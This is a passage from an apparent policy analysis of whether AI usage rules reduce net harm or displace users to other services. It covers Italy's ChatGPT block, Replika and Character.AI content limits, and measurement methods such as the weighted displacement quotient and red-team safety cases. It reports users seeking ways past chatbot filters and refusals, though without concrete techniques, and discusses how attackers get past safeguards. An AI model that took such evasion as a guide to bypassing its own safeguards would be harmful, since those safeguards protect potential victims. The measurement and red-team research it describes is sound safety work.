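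Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian GitHub users with about 6,400 in Austria and France. They reported that the Italian developers published around 50 percent fewer releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install, in the first two working days of the block. Releases then recovered, and the fall was probably due to people losing time looking for a way round the block. Only about 2.4 percent of developers published a release on a given day, so the 50 percent fall was an estimated drop of 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

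A year later the same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian developers' work, except that developers became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task) on a given day. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more active in the first two working days of the block. Before the block, they may have wasted time on faulty ChatGPT code that they could not easily check, or the chatbot may have distracted them.

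Both versions contain the same evidence on evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block, much as Lang's team built a synthetic Louisiana. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They averaged 21 points higher over the week, but the increase faded quickly. The researchers also looked at Tor, free software that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of people connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by nearly 10 percent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. That is what one would expect if people were trying to reach a site that might reject them.

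Neither measure shows how many ChatGPT users bypassed the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for actual VPN use, and search data can't show whether people who looked for a VPN installed one. They also note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so people may have bypassed the block at home and done without ChatGPT at the office.

A four-day window also misses slower effects. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed code changes, and reduced developers' use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4 percent. The paper concludes that VPNs and rival chatbots are unlikely to have affected these results much.

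If nearly all developers had found a way around the block, their productivity over those four weeks should have been about the same as with ChatGPT. The lasting loss suggests that many developers didn't evade the block, or that their workarounds were worse than the original. The share who evaded it can't be worked out from the loss, because nobody knows how much productivity a developer loses without any access to ChatGPT. Developers are better than most people at setting up a VPN, so evasion may have been rarer among other users.

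Evasion probably did little to weaken oversight here, because Italians who used a VPN were still using ChatGPT. The regulator was worried about the collection of personal data, which probably continued at about the same rate for each person who evaded the block. The block could reduce it only for people who stopped or who moved to a service that collected less. Neither research team measured privacy harm or counted how many people took up another AI tool, although GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available throughout.

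### Replika and the cost of stopping

Two months earlier, in February 2023, a ruling by the same Italian authority had led Replika to remove erotic role-play from its app, in which each user customises and talks to one AI companion (Fabes, 2026, *Me and My Bot*). Users wrote many Reddit posts about grief and betrayal, and moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. The company's chief executive later acknowledged that users' companions had lost their personalities. Within weeks, the company began to restore the feature for some users.

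Grieving users had a reason to stay, because the companion they had spent months talking to could only come back on Replika. Another app could offer only a new character. Switching services should therefore be harder for companion users than for Pornhub visitors, even though both groups use these services alone.

None of the Reddit studies of companion users reports how many left Replika. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,383 posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described their own romantic relationship with an AI. Over those years the discussion shifted from happy accounts of intimacy towards platform rules, technical problems and effects on users' lives. Counting leavers in these posts would be misleading, because the researchers developed their search partly from posts containing phrases such as "quit Replika" and "stopped using", which probably favours posts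 about quitting, and because anyone who left without posting is missing.

The rule seems to have affected much more than sexual content. Fabes used three AI models to classify 5,504 posts from companion forums. Of the 970 that were mainly about the writer's relationship with their own bot, 452 were about companionship, 445 about romance and only 73 about sexual role-play. Fabes cautions that forum rules and embarrassment may keep sexual posts rare, and that a post about companionship may mention sex in passing. Still, many Replika users described losing a partner, not just a feature, so a rule aimed at one activity can disrupt other uses of a service.

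This complicates the break-even calculation, which treats people who stop as suffering no harm from stopping. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 units of harmful activity stopped, 10 evaded in place and 30 moved, and the break-even multiplier was 3. Suppose that each unit that stops also causes distress worth *c* units of harm. The break-even condition becomes

60*c* + 10 + 30*m* = 100, so *m* = 3 − 2*c*

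If the distress is a quarter as bad as the original harm, the multiplier drops to 2.5. If it is equally bad, the multiplier drops to 1, and the rule does no good unless the activity that moved becomes less harmful. How long the distress lasts also matters a great deal. Two weeks of grief might be worth accepting to end years of dependence, but nobody has followed Replika's users long enough to know whether that describes what happened to them.

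### How often companion users say they have switched

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) has the most specific figure on switching. The researchers collected 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 27,000 members, from December 2024 to August 2025. An AI model classified each post, and 664 of them showed whether the writer used one service or several. The last column of the table recalculates the shares as percentages of those 664 posts.

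| What the post described | Share of all 1,506 posts | Share of the 664 posts |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship on a single service | 29.7% | 67% |
| Comparing several services | 6.4% | 15% |
| Companions on several services at once | 3.5% | 8% |
| Switching from one service to another | 2.9% | 7% |

The 2.9 percent is about 44 posts, so a few misread posts would change it noticeably. When a second AI model repeated the classification, the two models agreed only moderately. The figure also covers every reason for switching, including price and a better voice, and isn't linked to any particular tightening of the rules.

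About 17 percent of the forum's posts were about coping with model updates and the loss of a companion, nearly six times as many as described a switch. The posts came from a period that included August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o from the standard menu. Some members found the service stricter afterwards, and one complained that it "pretty much won't go any further than a kiss." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after a backlash.

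Many of the responses that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe kept people on ChatGPT. Members saved old conversations, wrote instructions to recreate a companion's way of speaking, and shared ways round the limits on emotional attachment. One had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to the old model. Similarly, 28 percent of regular chatbot users in the UK survey had tried to get round a refusal. Most people find it easier to argue with a service or adjust it than to leave.

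Posts by people who say they are leaving overstate how many leave, because people angry enough to go have more reason to post than people who carry on as before. Some who announce that they are leaving may never go, and many who do go soon return, as the "tourists" on Voat showed. The posts also miss some departures, since anyone who gave up on AI companions altogether probably stopped reading the forum. The 2.9 percent is decent evidence that switching is rarer than complaining, but it doesn't measure the share of users who migrated.

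Posts on the forum also suggest where companion users are. ChatGPT appeared in 36.7 percent of posts, Claude in 3.5 percent, Character.AI in 2.6 percent and Replika in 1.6 percent. Only 1.3 percent mentioned open-weight models, including those people run themselves. Replika and Character.AI have their own forums, which partly explains their low shares. People who moved from a companion app to ChatGPT would have moved to a company that bans accounts and scans for dangerous users, so stricter rules can sometimes send people somewhere with more oversight.

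### Character.AI's filter and its age limit

Character.AI, which has more than 20 million active users, lets people write their own characters and share them. Over several years it restricted sexual replies. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts about the service and 2,468 of its characters. Users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. The filter could cut off a reply halfway through, and many users believed it had made the characters duller.

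Some of these users asked each other for ways past the filter and showed off their successes. One person who got bored described drifting between social media apps instead, a move that counts of people using rival chatbots would miss. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that heavier restrictions may send people to less regulated platforms, and they mention Janitor AI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI, which also host user-written characters. They did not measure whether anyone moved to these sites.

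Moving may be easier for these users than for Replika users. Of Character.AI's most popular characters, 39 percent came from existing games, shows or other fiction, and many of the rest set up a short scene, such as a meeting with a mafia boss. A user could recreate such a character on another site in a few minutes, but a companion with two years of shared history is much harder to copy.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. The Reddit research doesn't measure what happened next. Kieserman's team collected posts between April and July 2025 with a tool that withheld the latest seven months of posts, so the newest ones date from about December 2024.

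Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) give more direct evidence about the affected group in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums, used an AI model to pick out those that a teenager had probably written, and analysed quotations from 3,930 of them. The posts concern several services, including Character.AI. Some writers accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support and creative writing as well. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another quit after a platform put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face check, because they feared that hackers or strangers might identify them.

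Others tried to take their companions with them. One user copied old conversations into a different account to continue with the same characters. Another thought a copy on a different service would not feel like the same companion. A third could not bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement app with an AI coding tool. How much oversight remained in that case depends on whether the app used a hosted model or one running on the user's own machine.

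Namvarpour and colleagues did not count how many people responded in each way. Their AI model estimated age from clues such as references to school and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, it was usually right when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers. It would probably miss more of those trying to pass as adults, who were the most likely to have evaded the limit.

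Fabes collected posts in July 2026, after the age limit, and coded those about moving between services. But the published results combine them with posts about bots' memory and changes in personality. This combined category was the main topic of 955 posts, or 17 percent, so migration must account for less than that. The searches used phrases such as "soulmate" and "my AI", which would miss posts asking for a good alternative to Character.AI. Fabes also excluded Janitor AI's official forum because it consisted largely of announcements and support threads. With 1,166 posts, it was the largest forum in the original collection and a likely place to find people who had left Character.AI. The posts had no date limit, so the totals mix those from before and after November 2025.

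Reddit also has forums for Character.AI "runaways". They show that some users left and wanted company, but their members include people who visited once and people who still use Character.AI. Traffic to rival apps would be better evidence, but none of the Reddit studies includes it. Traffic data would also need careful interpretation, since app downloads overstated migration in Australia. The number of uncensored models can't replace traffic data, because it jumped in November 2025 when a free program made them much easier to produce.

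It is also unclear how much worse the alternatives are for a teenager, because Character.AI itself was not especially safe. Twenty-two percent of the descriptions of its most popular characters involved violence or abuse. Among those that gave a character's age, about one in five included someone aged 13 to 17. In Namvarpour's collection, one poster said a bot continued using sexual language after they told it they were underage. A site without a filter probably does more harm per hour, but the difference is smaller than if these teenagers had left a harmless service.

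Harm depends on how long people use a service as well as on its content. In Kieserman's study, some posters who called themselves addicted shared screen-time reports of 19 hours or more in a day. If the age limit cut a teenager's use from eight hours to two, and those two hours moved to a site that was twice as harmful per hour, total harm would fall by half. If the teenager stopped for only an evening and then went back to eight hours a day on the new site, they would be worse off. Australia's survey found no significant change in how often children used chatbots after they lost social media accounts, but it didn't measure what they do when they lose the chatbot.

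### China's rules on emotional dependence

In July 2026 China introduced rules on AI that fosters emotional dependence. These rules target the attachment, so they apply even to conversations that a filter for sexual content would allow. The Reddit studies cover English-language forums, so they cannot show what Chinese users did.

Kreitmeir and Raschky cite two earlier studies of Chinese internet controls. One found that users turned to circumvention tools when the government suddenly blocked Instagram. In the other, an experiment, researchers gave internet users such tools. Access alone did not increase their demand for less censored information, but access combined with encouragement to use it did. People seem to work hardest to recover something they already use and value. Someone who loses an AI companion is in a similar position to an Instagram user who lost access, so some would probably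 look for a way around the rules.

Where users moved would matter more than how many did. Foreign hosted services are beyond the reach of China's regulators, but the companies that run them can still watch for misuse. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models. Nobody has measured whether dependence is worse with foreign hosted services or open-weight models than with a Chinese companion app, and measuring it would be hard because dependence builds up over months.

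### Images of real people

Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate has no AI companion or community to keep, so any tool that works will do. In 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, tightened its rules on images of real people. The change could make models for producing such images harder to find, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

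The closest measured case is the closure of MrDeepfakes, after which activity rose on other sites. But MrDeepfakes distributed finished videos, so its closure is weak evidence about where people go when they lose a tool for making pictures. A proper count would have to cover websites and phone apps that "undress" people in photographs, as well as models run on home computers, which leave no traffic to measure.

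The victim, who never chose either service, is no better off because the picture came from a different tool. Reach can still change how much harm each picture does, since a picture that stays in a private chat usually spreads less than one on a public site. Harm might fall somewhat if Civitai's rules moved the same number of pictures into smaller groups, but it might rise if they moved people to tools that also offered to publish the results.

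### Nineteen days without two Claude models

According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Like Italy's block, the withdrawal was sudden, short and fully reversed, which makes it a good case to study. There seems to be no public count of where the users went.

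Most users had easy alternatives with similar oversight, such as an older Claude model or one from OpenAI or Google. Oversight would be lost for people who moved to open-weight models on their own machines. The letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* predicted that businesses and governments would move in that direction, but such moves take longer than 19 days, and a company may keep its new system after the old models return.

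Download figures for June 2026 would not show whether stricter rules led Claude users to switch, because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out that month and many people would have tried it anyway. Researchers would need to track individual customers to see whether they reduced their use of Claude on 12 June, what they used instead, and how many came back in July. Anthropic has records of the changes in Claude use, and its competitors have some records of what customers used instead. None of these companies can see what former customers did on their own computers.

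## How the net effect of an AI usage policy could be measured

To judge a new rule, an AI company needs to compare net harm under the rule with what it would have been without it. It also needs a separate figure for each category of misuse. A rule about malware and a rule about sexual role-play affect different people with different alternatives, and in a single total, a large fall in insults could hide a small rise in something much worse.

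A company's refusal rate doesn't measure the net effect of its usage policy, because it leaves out the requests that users take to other services. Suppose a company's model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, refuses 600 and answers 400. The company tightens its policy and the model now refuses 90 percent, but users take half of the requests to a service that answers everything. The model then answers only 50 harmful requests a day, and the other service answers 500. The refusal rate has risen from 60 to 90 percent, while the total number of harmful answers has risen from 400 to 550.

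Ban counts are no better, because an increase could come from more misuse, better detection, or the same people opening a new account after each ban.

### What criminologists have found

Police forces have a similar problem when they concentrate officers on a few streets, because offenders might move to nearby ones. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, designed a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, mainly to test this. The police put a nine-officer narcotics team into an area that previously had two officers, and ran patrols and undercover operations in an area known for prostitution. Officers were told not to give the surrounding streets extra attention. Trained observers recorded what they saw in more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to the targeted streets and two zones around them.

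The team's later summary, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010), reports that visible prostitution in the targeted streets fell by almost 70 percent in the first month and visible drug activity by 55 percent. Prostitution also fell in the surrounding streets, by 63 percent in the nearer zone and 55 percent in the farther one after adjusting for citywide trends. Drug activity fell there too, but it had been so low that most of the declines were not statistically significant. Criminologists call such declines in nearby areas a diffusion of benefits. The study had no comparison areas, so its results depend on how well citywide emergency calls reflected what would have happened anyway.

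Interviews with people the police had arrested help explain why so few moved. They lived nearby, knew the streets and had friends there, and drug dealers feared violence if they sold on someone else's territory. Only three prostitutes (9.7 percent) and six people arrested at the drug site (11.8 percent) said they had moved. Changing methods was more common. Some prostitutes, for example, evaded enforcement without moving by arranging to meet clients in advance, so that they did not have to wait on the street.

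*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place. It found signs of displacement in 26 percent of 574 checks and of a diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a review of focused policing, also concluded that displacement is far from inevitable.

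These percentages are rougher than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, and the rest did not examine displacement. The reviewers recorded whether the data were "consistent with" displacement, which is a weaker standard than showing that a measure caused it.

Most of the reasons people in Jersey City gave for staying put concern distance and territory, which hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot. Opening another one takes a minute, and nobody will attack them for using it. The offenders also didn't know where the police operation ended, so some probably avoided nearby streets that had no extra officers. This finding may apply better to chatbots, since someone banned by one AI company might assume that the others share its list of banned users, and hold back. No one has measured whether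 this happens.

Criminologists also know where to look for crime that has moved, because it usually stays close, but researchers studying AI have to guess where users have gone.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a simple way to compare what a measure prevented with what appeared nearby. Adapted to online services, the *weighted displacement quotient* is

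(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

*A* is the amount of harmful activity on the service that tightened its rules, *B* is the amount at the places its users are likely to go, and *C* is the amount at a control that the change should not affect. The subscript 0 means before the change and 1 means after it. Dividing by *C* adjusts for trends that affect all three.

Suppose harmful requests fall from 1,000 to 400 on the restricted service and rise from 500 to 800 on its rivals, while the control stays at 1,000. The top of the fraction is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the bottom is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the quotient is −0.5, which means that half of the reduction moved to the rivals. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) explains how to read the quotient. Between 0 and −1, displacement cancels part of the reduction. Below −1, the increase at *B* is larger than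 the fall at *A*. A positive value means that activity fell at *B* as well.

These readings make sense only if activity at *A* fell relative to the control. If it rose, the denominator changes sign, and a rule that failed could produce the same number as one that worked.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the quotient by *C₁* turns the top into the extra activity at *B*, beyond what the control's trend predicts, and the bottom into the shortfall at *A*. If all the extra activity at *B* came from *A*, the size of a negative quotient is the share of the removed activity that moved. The break-even multiplier is then 1 divided by that share. Each moved request would have to be twice as harmful to cancel the gain with a quotient of −0.5, and four times as harmful with −0.25.

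The choice of control matters a great deal for AI, because use is growing so quickly:

| What happens | A | B | C | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No general growth | 1,000 → 400 | 500 → 800 | 1,000 → 1,000 | −0.5 |
| All AI use grows by half | 1,000 → 600 | 500 → 1,200 | 1,000 → 1,500 | −0.5 |
| Users move to the control | 1,000 → 400 | 500 → 500 | 1,000 → 1,300 | +0.17 |

In the middle row, a company that ignored the control would see 400 fewer requests on its own service and 700 more elsewhere, and might conclude that its rule had backfired. In the bottom row, half of the removed activity has moved, as in the top row, but to the service the researcher chose as the control, so the quotient turns positive and wrongly suggests a diffusion of benefits. A rival chatbot is therefore a poor control. The same kind of misuse in a country where the rule hasn't started would be a better one,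 provided few people there use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

Cahill used the quotient to study crime around five public housing sites under redevelopment, with displacement zones reaching 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. In Washington, D.C., results were similar across zones and periods, and crime fell in the surrounding areas too. In Milwaukee the results varied, and some suggested displacement. An AI study should also calculate the quotient for several destinations and periods, and publish every result so that researchers can't report only the most convenient one.

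Cahill also warns that the quotient is only descriptive. It can indicate possible displacement, but it does not measure its absolute size and has no margin of error. It counts activity rather than harm, so it cannot show whether a request does more damage when a rival answers it.

### Where the data could come from

No single organisation holds the figures for *A*, *B* and *C*. These are the main designs that could supply them:

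| Design | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Requests in each category of misuse, by account or region, before and after the rule starts | The AI provider |
| Opt-in device panel | Time on each AI service, and use of software that runs models locally | Market research companies, some regulators |
| Linked survey | Answers about other services, matched to each person's refusals | The researchers and the provider |
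| Multi-model service | The model each account uses, and the requests each model refuses | The company that runs the service |
| Outcome records | Dated reports of fraud, abuse or other harm | Police, banks and hotlines |

In a staggered rollout, a provider introduces the rule for some users earlier than for others and compares how outcomes change in the two groups (a difference-in-differences design). Choosing the early accounts at random works better than choosing them by region, because regions differ and people can use a VPN to appear to be in another one. Someone with two accounts may still end up in both groups and use the account that the rule doesn't yet cover. The main bias is that the provider would count everyone who left as a success, including people who continued the misuse elsewhere.

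A device panel can follow people to other services, as Comscore's panel did for pornography sites. But panels include few of the relevant users. One study of Parler found only 344 suitable users in panels of more than 100,000 people. Criminals are also unlikely to install tracking software. Time spent on a chatbot's website is a poor measure of harm, because a scam email takes about as long to write as a harmless one.

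Surveys can ask about intentions, but people may hide misuse. One indirect method is the *list experiment*, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to misuse. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a trip". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used an AI model without restrictions to write a threatening message". If the average count is 1.90 in the first group and 1.95 in the second, about 5 percent of people have done what the sensitive statement describes.

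This method gives less precise estimates. If individual counts typically vary by about 1 around the average, a survey with 5,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to measure how many people try a jailbreak, but not how many use AI for a crime that one person in 1,000 commits. Linking the answers to account records would show whether people who met more refusals were more likely to use another service, but banned users would rarely agree to take part. An independent team should run the survey, because few people would confess to the company that could close their account.

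Some services let customers send requests to several companies' models from one account. Their records could show displacement within minutes, when one model refuses a request and the customer sends the same text to another. Customers who chose such a service probably switch more readily than most people. Each model's daily share of requests would also change for other reasons, including price cuts and new releases, so a study should follow individual accounts after a refusal and compare them with accounts that made similar requests just before the rule began.

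Fraud reports and calls to hotlines are the only source that includes harm from every venue, even from models on home computers. But the effect of one company's rule may be too small to detect. Suppose police receive 100,000 fraud reports a month, AI plays a part in 2 percent of them, and a rule prevents a tenth of those. Reports would fall by 200, but chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about 300. A synthetic control built from other countries could improve the comparison, but the effect would still have to be large to be detected.

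The number of reports also depends on how well companies detect abuse. An AI company that improves its detection of abuse images will send more reports to a hotline, even if the number of images is falling.

### Bounding use that leaves no record

Researchers cannot count what people do with models on home computers, but they can calculate the most and the least harmful use that could have moved elsewhere. In the example where harmful requests fall by 600 on the restricted service and rise by 300 on its rivals, the other 300 are unaccounted for. The quotient is −0.5 if all of those requests stopped and −1 if they all moved to local models. In the second case, if each request does equal harm, the rule has not reduced total harm.

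That range is too wide to guide a decision, but other data can narrow it. Suppose a device panel shows that at most 20 percent of the people who disappeared have used software for running models locally, and that they accounted for 20 percent of the missing requests. Then no more than 60 of the 300 moved to local models, and the quotient lies between −0.5 and −0.6. If requests on rival services are as harmful as before, the rule still reduces net harm unless each local request is more than five times as harmful:

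−600 + 300 + 60 × 5 = 0

This upper limit assumes that people don't make more requests after they move. The users who left Reddit for Voat in 2015 became 82 percent more active, so a careful study would also calculate the limit with 110 local requests instead of 60, which lowers the break-even figure for local requests from 5 to about 2.7. The people most likely to use a local model for serious crime are the least likely to be in the panel, so the method suits common misuse much better than rare and dangerous misuse.

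### Severe harms

A company could reasonably test a new rule against insulting messages by delaying it for a random half of its users. Because it could not do the same with safeguards against biological weapons or other severe harms, researchers have to estimate the effect of those safeguards without withholding them.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a method. Experts write a set of dangerous requests, and a *red team*, people whom the company pays to attack its own safeguards, tries to get the model to answer them. The company records how long this takes and adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker. The risk per year is then

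risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. Safeguards only add the time needed to get round them, so an attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first. Clymer and colleagues define the model's uplift as this risk minus the risk with no AI assistant.

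The proposal gives a company a continuous estimate instead of a pass or fail. The red team would keep working after release, and the company would have a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access if the estimate rose towards a limit set in advance. But Clymer and colleagues compare the company's assistant with no assistant at all, while a real attacker might use an open-weight model. They also assume a fixed number of attempts a year. A simplified example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose that ten people a year try to build a weapon, that each has a 10 percent chance of success once they have done enough work, and that some lose patience before then:

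| What the attackers use | Weeks needed | People who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model without safeguards | 4 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Open-weight model | 5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Hosted model with safeguards | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| No AI | 12 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the hosted model were the only one available, its safeguards would prevent 0.6 successes a year. But attackers who can download the open-weight model will choose the quicker route, so the safeguards prevent only 0.2, reducing expected successes from 0.8 to 0.6. To estimate the net effect, the red team would have to attempt the same tasks with the best open-weight model too. Clymer and colleagues choose assumptions that avoid understating the risk from a company's own assistant. Those assumptions aren't cautious for estimating net harm, because ignoring the alternatives overstates what the safeguards achieve.

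They call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also say the approach is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause serious damage, because the company would have no time to react. The formula leaves out the chance that a hosted model's provider notices an attacker and calls the police.

Rare disasters are also a problem for any study that reports an average. Suppose a rule prevents 600 frauds costing $1,000 each, a gain of $600,000, but adds a 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody who leaves for an unmonitored model causes $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, which exceeds the gain, so the rule is harmful overall. Yet about 9,999 out of 10,000 repetitions of the study would show a gain.

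Collecting more data on ordinary users would not fix this. It makes sense to report severe categories separately, using threat experts' estimates and showing how much the experts disagree. The added risk could also be negative, since an attacker who moves may get a weaker model, though AISI's hacking tests suggest a gap of only a few months.

### What legitimate users lose

A rule that reduces net harm may still be bad if it gets in the way of too many other people. Suppose a new filter refuses 10,000 requests a day and 1 percent of them are harmful. The other 9,900 came from people with acceptable reasons. If finding an answer elsewhere takes three minutes per request, these people lose 495 hours a day, and some will never get the answer.

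A company can estimate the share of refusals that are mistaken by having people review a random sample, which is much easier than measuring displacement. The reviewers see only the request, so they may be unable to tell a nurse from a careful criminal. Lost time also understates the loss to users who can't easily replace what they had, like the people whose Replika companions changed. The net-harm figure excludes these losses because reasonable people will disagree about how much inconvenience to legitimate users is justified to prevent a fraud.

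### A study that a provider could run

A chatbot company that plans to refuse more requests for harassing messages about private individuals could first test the rule on some users. Harassment is common enough to measure, and a short delay for everyone else would not weaken anyone's current safeguards.

The company and a market research firm would recruit 50,000 regular users of the chatbot, expecting about a fifth to drop out. A random half would get the new rule immediately, and the rest would get it 12 weeks later. All participants would agree to install software on their phones and computers that sorts their requests to any AI service, including local models, into categories and sends the researchers only the totals. A university team would hold the data so that neither company could see who wrote what.

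Suppose 4 percent of the later group ask some AI service for a harassing message during the 12 weeks. Before the study begins, the company publishes its threshold, for example that the rule is worth keeping only if the figure in the early group is at least 0.8 percentage points lower. With 20,000 people left in each group, the margin of error on the difference is a little under 0.4 points. The published plan would also say what happens next:

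- If the estimated fall is 0.8 points or more, the rule goes ahead for everyone.
- If the whole margin of error lies below 0.8 points, the company withdraws or redesigns the rule. A fall from 4.0 to 3.6 percent would give a range of about 0.03 to 0.77 points, so it would count as a failure even if requests on the company's own chatbot had halved.
- If the result lies between these, the company extends the study to more people.

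Reviewers would also read 1,000 refused requests, with the users' permission. If more than half were legitimate, the company would rewrite the rule regardless of whether harassment had fallen.

Random assignment makes the displacement quotient simpler to calculate, because the group that gets the policy later serves as the control. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups' requests to other services by the difference between their requests to the company's chatbot. They should also grade the messages by severity, in case people who move to other services receive more severe ones.

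The study is large but not unrealistic. Comscore's panel has about 550,000 US adults. If they use chatbots as often as British adults do, nearly 200,000 of them use one every week, and a chatbot used by a quarter of those could have the 50,000 users the study needs. But many would refuse to install the extra software, so the researchers would probably also have to recruit outside the panel.

Rarer misuse quickly becomes impractical to study this way. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, a study needs about 8,500 people in each group if 4 percent misuse AI, about 35,000 if 1 percent do, and about 350,000 if 1 in 1,000 do. Even for harassment, people who know that software is counting their requests may behave better than usual. The study would also miss moves that people make together. If only half of a group of friends get the new rule, they have less reason to look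 for another service than if all of them got it. Twelve weeks may also be too short, since Cahill found that effects in Milwaukee grew with time.

Companies have recently given outsiders more access to the kind of records such a study needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire working in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. This access could let them check the company's part of a displacement study, but they would still need data from another source on where users went.

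### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some companies already allow for displacement in their policies on the most severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

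Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if one careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee adds that earlier versions also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

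Some of Anthropic's commitments also become stricter when its competitors improve their safety. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own models if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

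A lax rival weakens the case for safeguards only if attackers would use its model and do as well with it. Most of the criminals in companies' published reports stayed on hosted services with strict rules, although those reports miss the ones who left for good. In the example of the ten attackers, removing the hosted model's safeguards would have raised expected successes from 0.6 to 0.8 a year, even though an open-weight model without safeguards was already available. Removing them would have added no risk only if the open-weight model were just as useful to attackers. Keeping OpenAI's promise to check the overall risk therefore requires testing its model and the rival's on the same dangerous tasks. The test would be more convincing if outsiders ran it, because a company that wants to relax an expensive safeguard has a stake in the result.

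When one company relaxes a safeguard, it also changes the options available to other companies' users. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* supports being honest about what one company can promise but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, someone refused by a strict company would have a wider choice of capable models to move to, and the remaining strict companies would have a stronger argument for relaxing their rules too.
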